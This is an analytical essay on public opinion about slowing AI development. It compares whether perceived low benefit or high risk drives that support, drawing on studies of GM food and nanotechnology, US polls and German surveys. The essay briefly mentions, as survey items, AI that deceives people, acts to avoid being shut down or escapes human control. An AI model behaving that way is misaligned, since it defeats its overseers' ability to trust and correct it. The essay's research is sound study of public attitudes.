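In a survey fielded in both the United States and Europe, Americans were more favorable to GM food than Europeans, and Gaskell and colleagues think perceived benefit may be an important reason. Of the Americans, 69% agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of the Europeans. But *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 70 articles, found that Europeans perceived greater risks as well as smaller benefits than people in North America and Asia. Either difference could lower European support, so comparing the continents can't show which one is responsible.

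People may also see little benefit in GM food because they dislike it. In *Biased perception about gene technology*, Siegrist, Hartmann and Sütterlin (2016) asked people how important it was for a farmer to get a larger corn harvest, and so more revenue, from a new variety. Some participants read that the variety came from traditional breeding and others that it was genetically modified. In two experiments, people judged the same harvest less important for the farmer when the corn was GM. Europeans who told the Eurobarometer that GM food had no benefits may have been partly expressing a dislike of it.

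Distrust could also have contributed to both beliefs. Gaskell and colleagues measured trust by asking whether government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology. Among people who saw a benefit, those with more trust were less likely to see a risk. Among people who saw a risk, those with more trust were more likely to see a benefit. If distrust came first, advertising the benefits of GM food might have persuaded few doubters.

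Other studies of food don't consistently find that perceived benefit matters more to acceptance than perceived risk. In *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, Bearth and Siegrist (2016) combined 26 studies of new food technologies. The correlation of each perception with acceptance varied greatly from study to study, as did the correlation between the two perceptions. The European result for GM food in 1999 is therefore a poor guide even to other foods, let alone to AI.

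In a more recent survey of 884 Czechs, Cabelkova, Sanova and colleagues (2024), in *The moderating role of perceived health risks*, found that health risks were the main reason people were unwilling to buy GM food. *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture*, which focuses on Poland, also describes risk as still central to attitudes. In one survey it cites, the 745 respondents were more likely to associate GM food with benefits than with risks, but worries about health and the environment were still widespread.

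These findings could be compatible with those of Gaskell and colleagues. People are more likely to consider their own health when asked about a food they might eat every day than when asked a general question about "future generations". Who benefits also matters. Higher yields mostly help farmers, and *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* cites earlier research in which people accepted GM food particularly when it benefited consumers directly. For the same reason, people could be reluctant to accept an AI model that raises a company's profits.

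### Nuclear power and nanotechnology

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because people associate it with disasters. *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition* (2019), a meta-analysis of research on nuclear energy, found that perceived benefits, risks and costs were all substantially related to acceptance, as were trust and knowledge. The findings also varied by country and period of data collection, so public views of nuclear power don't depend only on the technology itself.

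Benefit seemed to matter more for food made or packaged with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Among the beliefs they studied, the Swiss social psychologist Michael Siegrist and colleagues found that perceived benefit was the most important predictor of whether people would buy such food, according to the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk (2007).

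But offering a benefit was not enough to make these foods attractive. Siegrist and colleagues also ran two representative mail surveys in German-speaking Switzerland, with 255 and 260 respondents, about products with clear health benefits. According to the review *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology*, people still found a food less attractive if it was a nanotechnology product, and they valued a health benefit more when it came from a natural additive. Perceived benefit could therefore be the best predictor of who is willing to buy these foods, even though adding a real benefit would not persuade many of the unwilling. The same may be true of AI. Some people might value a cure for cancer less because AI had helped to find it, just as the participants in Siegrist's corn experiments valued the same harvest less when it came from GM crops.

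### From shopping to slowing an industry

Studies of what people are willing to buy probably overstate how much low benefit contributes to support for slowing AI. Someone who sees no point in a yogurt with engineered nanoparticles has reason enough not to buy it. But slowing an industry also takes something away from other people, and low benefit alone is no reason to do that. The Eurobarometer question about encouraging GM food is a better comparison because it concerned what society should do, though it didn't cover whether anyone should be stopped.

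Some technologies are also easier to avoid than others. Gaskell and colleagues contrast GM food with mobile phones, whose use grew every year despite reports that they might damage children's brains. They attribute this to the phones' usefulness, but also note that using one is voluntary, whereas the labeling of GM food was controversial. Exposure to AI is only partly voluntary, since people can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether their employer replaces them with one. If Starr was right that people tolerate far less risk when they have no choice, someone could happily use AI every day and still want companies to develop it more slowly.

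A shopper who rejects GM food loses little, because ordinary food is just as good. Participants in the European group discussions applied this reasoning even to medicine. They wondered whether it would be easier to persuade people to carry organ donor cards than to breed genetically modified pigs for transplants. Many uses of AI also have an adequate substitute, such as a customer service line answered by a person, but a treatment that nobody would find without AI does not. Answers to poll questions about the pace of "AI" may depend on which of these uses respondents have in mind, and people who want chatbots slowed down might still want medical research to go faster.

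The studies of food are the least informative about catastrophe. People who worried about GM food were thinking of their health, the environment and the ethics of altering living things. Gaskell and colleagues measured risk with a statement about future generations, and the experiments on the affect heuristic used a general scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky". Neither measure mentioned human extinction. A person could give the same rating to a small chance of an allergic reaction and a small chance that everyone dies, although the loss, *L*, is far greater in the second case. Risk may have had a modest weight in judgments of GM food simply because the harms people imagined were modest.

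The GM survey suggests a way to test the two explanations on AI. If people weigh benefit against risk, the perceived risk of catastrophe should be a stronger predictor of how fast they want AI to develop among those who expect it to do a lot of good than among those who expect little good. Ordinary harm could be enough to make the second group want a delay.

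## What polls show about expected benefit, expected harm and the wish to slow AI

The CBS News poll of September 2026 found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring. They were less optimistic about jobs, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Overall, the poll found more pessimism than optimism.

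The public's hope that AI will bring scientific advances counts against the low-benefit explanation only if many of the hopeful people also want AI slowed. If, hypothetically, 60% of adults were hopeful about AI and 60% wanted it slowed, anywhere from 20% to 60% of adults could hold both views. If the overlap is small, most people who want AI slowed are not hopeful about it, and the low-benefit explanation may well be right.

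Comparing the same people's answers to several questions is therefore more useful. CBS News (2026) made one such comparison in a survey of 2,500 adults on March 16–19. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and those who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to choose restriction. This suggests that ordinary harm matters. However, restricting AI doesn't have to mean slowing it, and people who expect job losses may also expect less benefit from AI.

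CBS News/YouGov (2026) interviewed 2,064 adults on May 13–15. Of these, 71% thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to replace workers. These shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% of adults must have thought the companies were trying to do both. However, someone could think the companies are trying to cure diseases and still doubt that they will.

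### How much good people expect

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3, 2026, 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to Smith (2026), in *Poll*. Questions about AI's net effect, including this one, can't show how much good people expect. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same result using the word "costs" instead of "risks," and "costs" suggests electricity bills more than catastrophe.

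The NBC question doesn't measure overall opinion either. Only 46% of the voters viewed AI negatively, so at least 11% thought its risks outweigh its benefits without viewing it negatively.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults on October 7–16, 2025, for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents rated separately how beneficial and how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. Each rating had five possible answers, and the table shows how many people chose one of the top two.

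| AI's effect on | Highly beneficial | Highly risky |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 25.5% | 48.6% |
| The average American | 22.7% | 34.7% |
| The respondent personally | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Most people expected some benefit from AI, but few expected great benefits. Half chose the middle answer, that AI would be "somewhat beneficial" for society, and only 8% said "not at all beneficial". On benefit, 25% of respondents chose one of the two lowest answers, and 14% did so on risk. This means that 60% or more of adults thought AI would be both at least somewhat beneficial and at least somewhat risky.

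The low-benefit explanation is wrong if it means that most Americans see no use in AI, but it could still be right if it means that they expect only small benefits. The choice to delay depends on *b*, the benefit a person would lose by waiting, and "somewhat beneficial" could mean anything from quicker emails to better cancer screening. Someone thinking of emails would lose very little by waiting a year.

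The table also shows that respondents were about as likely to expect large benefits for themselves as for society. This casts doubt on a popular version of the low-benefit explanation, that people think AI will help society but not them. Twice as many respondents considered the risk high for society as for themselves. If these people want AI slowed, concern for others may be a larger part of the reason than self-interest. However, Eom and colleagues didn't ask about pace, and 61% of their respondents supported research involving AI.

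For some people, the amount of benefit may not matter. Half of respondents disagreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, while 26.5% agreed. Taken literally, their answer means that no medical breakthrough would change their minds. Moral objections to GM food may likewise have had little to do with its usefulness. But people who expect no benefits can easily say that benefits wouldn't matter. In the same survey, 36% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI.

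A more recent Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens, conducted from May 29 to June 1, 2026, also found substantial hope. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports that 61% believed AI has a strong capacity to alleviate suffering and unlock new possibilities. The share was 65% among both Trump and Harris supporters. When respondents predicted how AI would affect their own lives, the most common answer was "somewhat positive", at 28%, though 19% expected a somewhat negative effect and 16% a very negative one. They were more pessimistic about the economy, with 29% expecting AI's effects there to be more negative than positive.

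People can believe that AI has the capacity to relieve suffering without expecting it to do so. A nurse might think AI could find new antibiotics but expect companies to spend most of their effort on advertising. She would expect little benefit even though she is one of the 61%. Weimer also reports that more than 70% of men, women, Democrats and Republicans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. This distrust might lead people to discount benefits they consider technically possible.

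The benefit people expect also depends on what AI is used for. In a Quinnipiac poll published on March 30, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education and 27% thought it would do more good, while the public was divided on health care (Quinnipiac University, 2026). A person who hears "AI" and thinks of students cheating on essays will probably expect less good from it than one who thinks of cancer scans.

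YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another Economist/YouGov poll, in September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Within a week, the AP-NORC poll found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Unless the two samples were very different, many Republicans who think AI is developing too fast don't consider its risks very serious. They might expect little benefit, or think that moderately serious risks are reason enough to want slower development.

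### Expected harm to oneself

The share of Americans who expect AI to harm them personally varies widely between polls. In the Wisconsin survey, 24% considered AI highly risky for themselves. The Economist/YouGov poll of May and June found that 35% expected a negative effect on their lives. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a Pew survey in which 43% thought that more use of AI would harm them. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

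Some of this spread may come from real changes in opinion between the polls, but the answer choices also affect the results. Roser compared five surveys of attitudes to AI and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's results for education have no middle category, so someone who expected about as much good as harm had to pick a side or decline to answer.

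In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that polls the public on AI, offered more gradations of good and harm, and 48% leaned toward good. Elsey and Moss (2023) suggest in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can "think for themselves" may also have made people imagine something hostile.

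A swing from 9% to 48% in three months is far too large to attribute to changes in public opinion alone. It is also a reason not to draw conclusions about how expected harm and support for a slowdown are related when the two figures come from different polls.

### Supporting a pause without expecting net harm

In an older poll, Rethink Priorities asked the same people whether AI would do more harm than good and whether they supported a pause. It surveyed 2,444 adults on April 14, 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month halt to some AI development. Respondents read that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed with it. Elsey and Moss estimate that 51% of American adults supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They also estimate that 31% expected AI to do more harm than good.

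By these estimates, 51% of adults supported the pause and 31% expected AI to do more harm than good. At least 20% of adults therefore supported the pause without expecting net harm, even if everyone who did expect it was a supporter. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 51%, because the people who expected net harm might not all have supported the pause.

This calculation only works if both percentages describe the same people. Subtracting the 41% who expected more harm in Monmouth's poll from the 51% support in Rethink Priorities' poll would lower the minimum to 10%. Subtracting the 31% who expected net harm in Rethink Priorities' poll from the 60% support that YouGov found when it gave arguments on both sides would raise it to 29%. Neither result means much, because the pollsters asked different people different questions at different times. Estimates from a single sample also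 have errors. If support were really 48% and the share expecting net harm 34%, the minimum would be 14%.

The 20% who supported a pause without expecting net harm may not have expected net benefit either. In the same poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, 19% expected an even balance and 2% had no opinion. The last two groups total 21%, so they could account for all of the 20%, and the totals don't prove that anyone who expected more good than harm wanted a pause.

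The same subtraction works for other beliefs that Elsey and Moss measured.

| Belief about AI | Adults who held it | Minimum share who supported a pause without holding it |
|---|---|---|
| It will do more harm than good | 31% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | 29% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | 42% |
| Its negative effects worry me at least a fair amount in daily life | 28% | 23% |

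Most supporters of the pause, at least 29 out of every 51, did not think AI was even moderately likely to cause extinction in the next 50 years. So a strong version of the high-risk explanation, that most supporters thought disaster was quite likely, was false in April 2023. But people who called extinction "slightly likely" might still have thought it likely enough to matter, since even a slight chance can justify a short pause if the loss, *L*, is large enough.

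At least 23% supported a pause while worrying about AI only a little or not at all. This is what one would expect if they thought they would lose almost nothing from a delay, because even a mild worry would then be enough reason to support one. But answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so some people may have agreed to a pause simply because it sounded prudent.

These totals can't show how many people supported the pause without expecting net harm or thinking extinction at least moderately likely. The 31% who held the first belief and the 22% who held the second add up to 53%, slightly more than the 51% who supported the pause, so every supporter could have held at least one of these beliefs.

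Pew's more recent survey, from February 2026, also shows how little the totals can settle. It found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. At least 47% of adults must therefore have found the pace too fast without expecting a positive effect. That is about three-quarters of those who found it too fast, which looks like good evidence for the low-benefit explanation.

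Pew's totals don't show whether people who expect a positive effect from AI are less likely to find its pace too fast. Overall, 84% of adults did not expect a positive effect, and 63% found the pace too fast. These totals are compatible with 63% of optimists and 63% of everyone else finding it too fast, in which case expecting a positive effect makes no difference. They are also compatible with no optimists and 75% of everyone else finding it too fast. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires comparing the answers of individual people.

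Elsey and Moss ran a regression that included several beliefs about AI as well as age, sex, income and other characteristics. Expecting more harm, worrying more and thinking extinction within 50 years more likely each predicted more support for a pause, with the other beliefs held fixed. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. This fits both explanations, partly because the question about good and harm again combined benefits and harms in one answer.

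Differences between age groups are harder to explain by high perceived risk. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause but the least likely to think AI might cause extinction. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should, other things equal, want advanced AI sooner than the young do, because they have less time to wait for better medicine. They may have favored a pause partly because they expected little benefit from AI. In the Wisconsin survey two and a half years later, people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect large benefits for society.

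Older people differ from younger ones in many other ways, however, and the pattern may not have lasted. In the NBC poll of March 2026, voters under 35 had the worst opinion of AI. Negative views exceeded positive ones by 44 points among men aged 18–34, while positive views led by 2 points among men over 50.

### Why 4% is a poor measure of catastrophe risk

The Rethink Priorities poll also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, which ranked below nuclear war (42%), a pandemic (8%), climate change and an asteroid impact. A skeptic might conclude that hardly anyone feared catastrophe from AI, so the high-risk explanation could apply to at most a few percent of the public.

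But a ranking doesn't measure probability. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 15% chance of ending humanity and AI has a 10% chance would choose nuclear war, despite being very worried about AI. Someone who thinks every cause is very unlikely might still choose AI if it seems more likely than the others. When asked directly in the same poll, 22% of adults said AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, more than five times the 4% who chose AI.

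A person's choice also depends on what they think about the other threats. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to name climate change, which left fewer of them to name anything else. A Democrat who became convinced that climate change could not cause extinction might switch to AI without becoming more afraid of it.

Questions about likelihood also have problems. A YouGov poll from the same month asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, and 17% said very likely while 27% said somewhat likely. Those 44% may have included people thinking of the distant future, and a distant risk would be a weak reason to want a pause today. It would be better to ask for the percentage chance of extinction within a stated period, and how much a delay would change it, than to use this question or Quinnipiac's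 September 2026 question about concern for human survival.

### The Future of Life Institute survey

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey that asked people to judge particular benefits and risks as reasons for and against developing advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 open letter, commissioned the survey. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

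Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The description named companies trying to build it and mentioned that supporters expect many benefits while critics warn of significant risks. Respondents later read a similar description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

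Each listed benefit struck a majority of respondents as a good reason to develop AI. For expert-level AI, the share was highest for curing diseases (83%), followed by education and health care regardless of income or location (75%), economic growth (70%), addressing climate change (66%), eliminating dangerous jobs (65%), competing with other countries (60%) and new institutions for cooperation (57%). The shares for superhuman AI were somewhat lower, ranging from 67% for solving major scientific challenges to 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness.

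Majorities also considered every risk a good reason *not* to develop the technology. For expert-level AI, the share ranged from 59% for systems that improve without human permission to 64% for systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and it was 61% for mass unemployment. For superhuman AI, 66% considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop it.

Most respondents accepted the benefits but still wanted AI developed cautiously. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. While 17% wanted nobody ever to develop expert-level AI, another 40% wanted to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% held one of these two views,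 including 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop it.

Since 83% accepted curing diseases as a good reason and 73% supported slow development, at least 56% of adults did both. At least 47% accepted that reason and supported an immediate pause. These people wanted to slow or pause AI even though they saw something worth having in it. This overlap is harder to reconcile with the low-benefit explanation than anything in the 2023 poll.

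But the survey measured whether people value the promised benefits of AI, and perceived benefit also depends on whether people expect those benefits to arrive. A respondent could truthfully call a cure for cancer a very good reason to build AI while believing that AI will never produce one. Similarly, the 66% may include many who think extinction would be a good reason to stop but believe it will never happen.

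The questions about risk may also have confused some people. Respondents rated each risk on a scale from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% rated the potential extinction of humanity as a bad reason. Some of them may have thought that the risk of extinction was a poor argument, but others may have meant that extinction would be bad.

FLI's account of the survey favors its own campaign for limits on advanced AI. FLI wrote that the public's preference for strong oversight "signals a clear mandate", and highlighted "replacement" and "extinction" as the leading reasons against development. Yet between 61% and 66% of respondents found each of the six risks of superhuman AI persuasive. Such small differences are weak evidence that extinction mattered most. Mass unemployment, which was listed as a risk of expert-level AI, persuaded almost as many people.

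The 73% is ambiguous too, because "slow, heavily regulated" combines a pace with a policy. Respondents also rated each approach separately, and at least 37% must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than a precise preference about pace.

Bryson Gillette also sorted respondents by how well they knew what AI can already do. Of the sample, 24% scored high, 61% moderate and 15% low.

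| Answer | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Harmful pursuit of its goals is a good reason not to | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| Potential extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Nobody should develop expert-level AI, at least until it is safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |

The group that found medical benefits most persuasive was also the most opposed to developing expert-level AI under current conditions. If people opposed it mainly because they expected little benefit, we would expect this group to be the least opposed. This group also gave more weight to the risks, which could explain why they were more cautious despite seeing more good in the technology.

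The firm's knowledge score may partly reflect fear of AI. Respondents scored points for recognizing that AI can already deceive people and take actions to avoid being shut down, and someone who thinks of AI as dangerous is more likely to get these questions right. Low scorers may also have been less willing to give a definite answer to any question, which would lower all their percentages.

Two-thirds of the whole sample put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" above 60% if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. This question comes closer to measuring perceived catastrophe risk than most poll questions do, but "significant harm" could include mass unemployment, and the question covers only AI developed without proper safeguards. Someone who is sure that such AI would be a disaster, but also sure that the government will require safeguards, would expect little harm.

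### Reasons in people's own words

One way to find out why people want AI slowed is to ask them. Rethink Priorities did something close to this after its poll on the pause, when it asked 1,101 people whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and why. The one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey had found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In the later survey, researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

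The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems are more important. Another 23% said that AI won't cause extinction, and 22% said that it isn't a threat yet. About 9% said that AI will remain under human control, and about 9% mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

Only 9% brought up AI's benefits, but perceived benefit might still keep more people than that from worrying about AI. The statement mentioned nuclear war and pandemics but not benefits, so it prompted people to compare dangers. In the organization's earlier poll on the pause, 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI. Many people evidently view AI's benefits favorably without mentioning them when they explain an opinion about extinction.

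The study is also a one-sided source for explaining support for a slowdown, because it analyzed only people who rejected the statement. Those most likely to want AI slowed presumably accepted it. Comments from people who accepted it tended to be less informative, often just repeating that AI is risky. A person can also think that climate change deserves more attention than AI and still want AI slowed, so citing "other priorities" shows disagreement with the statement's ranking but doesn't reveal a view on AI's pace.

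Even a study that asked people directly why they want AI slowed might not find the real reason, because people may not know it themselves. They may dislike AI first, perhaps because their friends do or because they had a bad experience with a chatbot, and look for a reason only when an interviewer asks for one. They may sincerely believe that reason even if it played no part in forming their opinion. If someone had asked the people in Siegrist's corn experiments why they disliked GM corn, they might have answered that the larger harvest wasn't worth much, when in fact they believed this because they disliked the corn.

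The affect heuristic predicts the same for AI. People who distrust AI could say they want it slowed because it is useless or because it is dangerous, and which reason they give may depend on what they read recently. The order of the questions also matters. Participants in the Rethink Priorities study explained their answer just after giving it, so they had a motive to find a reason that justified it.

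A person's stated reason for wanting AI slowed can also be true but unnecessary to that preference. Suppose a man says he wants AI slowed because it has never done anything for him. Then AI helps find a drug that relieves his arthritis, and he says he wants it slowed because of his daughter's job. He wasn't lying the first time. He had more than one reason and gave the one that came to mind, so he still wanted AI slowed when that reason no longer applied.

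## What best predicts people's overall opinion of AI

People may not know why they hold an opinion, so researchers can look for the reasons indirectly. They ask people to rate AI's benefit, its risk and how good or bad it is overall, and then calculate which ratings go together. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues did this in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with 1,100 people in Germany, a sample that resembled the population in age, gender, education and region.

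The researchers, at RWTH Aachen University, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. Some were fairly ordinary, such as AI driving cars, and others were speculative, such as AI destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true. The last rating, which the researchers call value, measures overall opinion. Every scale had six answers and no neutral middle, and the researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100.

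On average across all 71 statements, people rated the developments as slightly likely (+13), fairly risky (+35), close to neutral in usefulness (−5) and somewhat negative overall (−20). Only 16 statements had a positive average value, and AI improving our health had the highest, at +24. The averages are low partly because the list included many developments that hardly anyone would welcome.

### Comparing statements and comparing people

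Brauner and colleagues could use these ratings to study why people prefer some developments to others, or why some people like AI more than others do.

To compare developments, the researchers averaged the ratings that roughly 230 people had given each statement. Statements that people considered more useful had a higher value (a correlation of 0.90), and statements that people considered riskier had a lower one (−0.80). The riskier statements also seemed less useful (−0.52), so the researchers used a regression to separate the two influences, which gave standardized coefficients of 0.67 for benefit and −0.49 for risk. Together, benefit and risk explained about 96% of the variance in value, so a statement's average benefit and risk were enough to predict its average value almost exactly.

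The abstract of the 2024 version gives slightly different coefficients, 0.71 and −0.50, from a simpler model that doesn't let the effect of benefit depend on the level of risk. *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the journal Technological Forecasting and Social Change, uses 0.67 and −0.49 in its abstract as well. Neither pair seems to be standardized, because the correlations above imply standardized coefficients of 0.67 and −0.45. The published figures look more like the change in value for each extra point of benefit or risk. Benefit is the stronger predictor in every version.

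How likely people thought a development was had almost no correlation with how they rated its value (0.05). But when rating value, participants were asked to assume that the development had come true, so they had no reason to consider its likelihood. Likelihood could still affect people's overall opinion of AI, because someone judging AI as a whole might well pay more attention to the outcomes they expect.

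The researchers averaged each participant's 15 ratings on each scale. Participants who saw more benefit in AI tended to value it more (a correlation of 0.87), and those who saw more risk tended to value it less (−0.75). Those who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (−0.64), as the affect heuristic predicts. A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), reports a regression on these averages. Benefit again had a larger coefficient (0.70) than risk (−0.36), and together they explained 82% of the variance in value. Age, gender and readiness to use technology and AI explained only about 7%.

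The comparison between people is more relevant to the low-benefit explanation, because knowing why Germans prefer AI that diagnoses diseases to AI that directs wars doesn't explain why one German is more hostile to AI than another. Averaging also hides individual disagreement, which is partly why the 96% figure is so high. One patient's bad experience with automated diagnosis would barely change an average across 230 people.

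### Where catastrophe falls

The table shows the average ratings of the statements about AI destroying humanity and escaping human control, along with some others for comparison.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serves criminals who misuse it | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
| escapes human control | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
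| leads to personal loneliness | +26 | +40 | −30 | −44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| creates valuable works of art | +15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |

On average, participants thought it somewhat likely that humans will lose control of AI within ten years, and somewhat unlikely that AI will destroy humanity. They disliked both prospects, but no more than they disliked several ordinary harms. They rated AI destroying humanity about as negatively as personal loneliness, and much less negatively than criminal misuse. On average, they rated 27 of the 71 statements as riskier than AI destroying humanity.

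In the German risk ratings, "high risk" can mean likely as well as terrible. People who were confident that AI would not destroy humanity may have called that risk low for that reason, though presumably few Germans would consider the destruction of humanity less bad than criminals misusing AI.

The value ratings are harder to explain, because participants were supposed to assume that the destruction had happened. The average was −43 on a scale whose most negative answer was −100, so at least 28% of the people who rated this statement must have chosen a milder answer. Some may have answered carelessly or refused to take the premise seriously. The 119 academic AI experts in the companion study gave the same statement a value of −81, although they considered it far less likely than the public did.

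These ratings make the study a poor test of how much catastrophe matters. Most of the 71 statements were about other things, such as surveillance, work and medicine, so the coefficient for risk mainly reflects ordinary harm. And if many people gave the end of humanity a mild rating without thinking about it, their ratings of the few statements about catastrophe don't measure how strongly they would feel if they thought about it.

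### Is "useful" just another word for "good"?

In the simpler model, a statement's value is approximately 0.71 times its benefit, minus 0.50 times its risk, plus one point. For AI destroying humanity, the low benefit (−29) lowers the value by 21 points and the high risk (+42) lowers it by another 21. The formula predicts −41, close to the actual −43.

Germans who called the end of humanity useless probably just meant that it would be bad. It is much less likely that they objected to its uselessness as much as to its danger. "Useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and participants rated both on similar scales, one after another, for 15 statements. "Risky" is further from "negative", since a person can consider skiing both risky and good. Benefit may therefore predict value better than risk does partly because the benefit question was more similar to the value question.

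European opinion of GM food suggests how much this overlap in meaning could matter. Wanting GM food encouraged and believing that it has benefits overlap less in meaning than the AI questions do. The model by Gaskell and colleagues left 73% of the variation in support for GM food unexplained, compared with 18% for the model of individual Germans' opinions of AI. The overlap may not account for the whole difference, because the German averages are more reliable than single answers.

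Brauner and colleagues measured each quality with a single question, so they couldn't check whether another wording would have changed the result. They also describe the ratings as quick, emotional judgments. The ratings therefore don't reveal people's specific concerns. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) gives the example of AI deciding legal cases, which the German participants considered very risky. They might have feared biased verdicts or errors that no one could appeal, or disliked the idea of a machine as a judge.

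Some newer surveys use several questions for each quality. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries four questions about AI's benefits for society and four about its risks. The scores therefore depend less on the wording of any one question. But the risk score still mixes ordinary harms, such as unemployment and the manipulation of voters, with existential threats to humanity.

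### Experts and Chinese participants

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), the companion study published in *AI & Society*, compared the German public with the 119 experts, most of whom worked in Germany. The researchers invited about 450 people, partly through their own academic networks, and 11 of the experts they included claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

| Comparison | Group | Coefficient for benefit | Coefficient for risk |
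|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | Public | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Between people | Experts | 0.62 | −0.20 |
| Between statements | Public | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Between statements | Experts | 0.80 | −0.48 |

Benefit weighed more than risk in all four regressions. In the comparison between people, it weighed about twice as much as risk for the public and three times as much for the experts. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily, possibly because they are more familiar with AI.

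The comparison between statements supports this less well than the paper suggests. When experts saw one development as riskier than another, they rated it lower overall, by almost as much as the public did. Experts differed from the public mainly in giving more weight to benefit. So an expert who worries about AI more than colleagues do may still have an overall opinion similar to theirs, but experts do consider the risks of particular uses.

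Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, found that benefit had more weight than risk among German participants, while the two mattered about equally among Chinese participants. They asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China to rate the same statements. Across statements, the German coefficients were 0.72 for benefit and −0.34 for risk, and the Chinese ones were 0.48 and −0.46. The Chinese participants also had a more favorable opinion of AI than their ratings of benefit and risk could explain, which the researchers think might reflect trust in the government.

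This is weak evidence about either country. The participants were mostly young, highly educated people whom the researchers recruited through friends, family and colleagues, and only about a dozen people in each country rated any one statement. For AI escaping human control, the average value was −67 among the Germans and −4 among the Chinese. The gap could reflect a real difference in attitudes, but with so few ratings, a handful of unusual answers could account for much of it. No equivalent comparison exists for the United States, and Brauner has wondered whether a specifically German anxiety affected the main study's results.

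### From disliking AI to wanting it slower

*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Brauner as suggesting that developers and policymakers who want people to accept AI may do better to highlight its benefits than to reduce its risks. Brauner called this finding controversial, given how real some of the dangers are. The suggestion also doesn't follow from the regressions, since people may call AI useful because they already like it.

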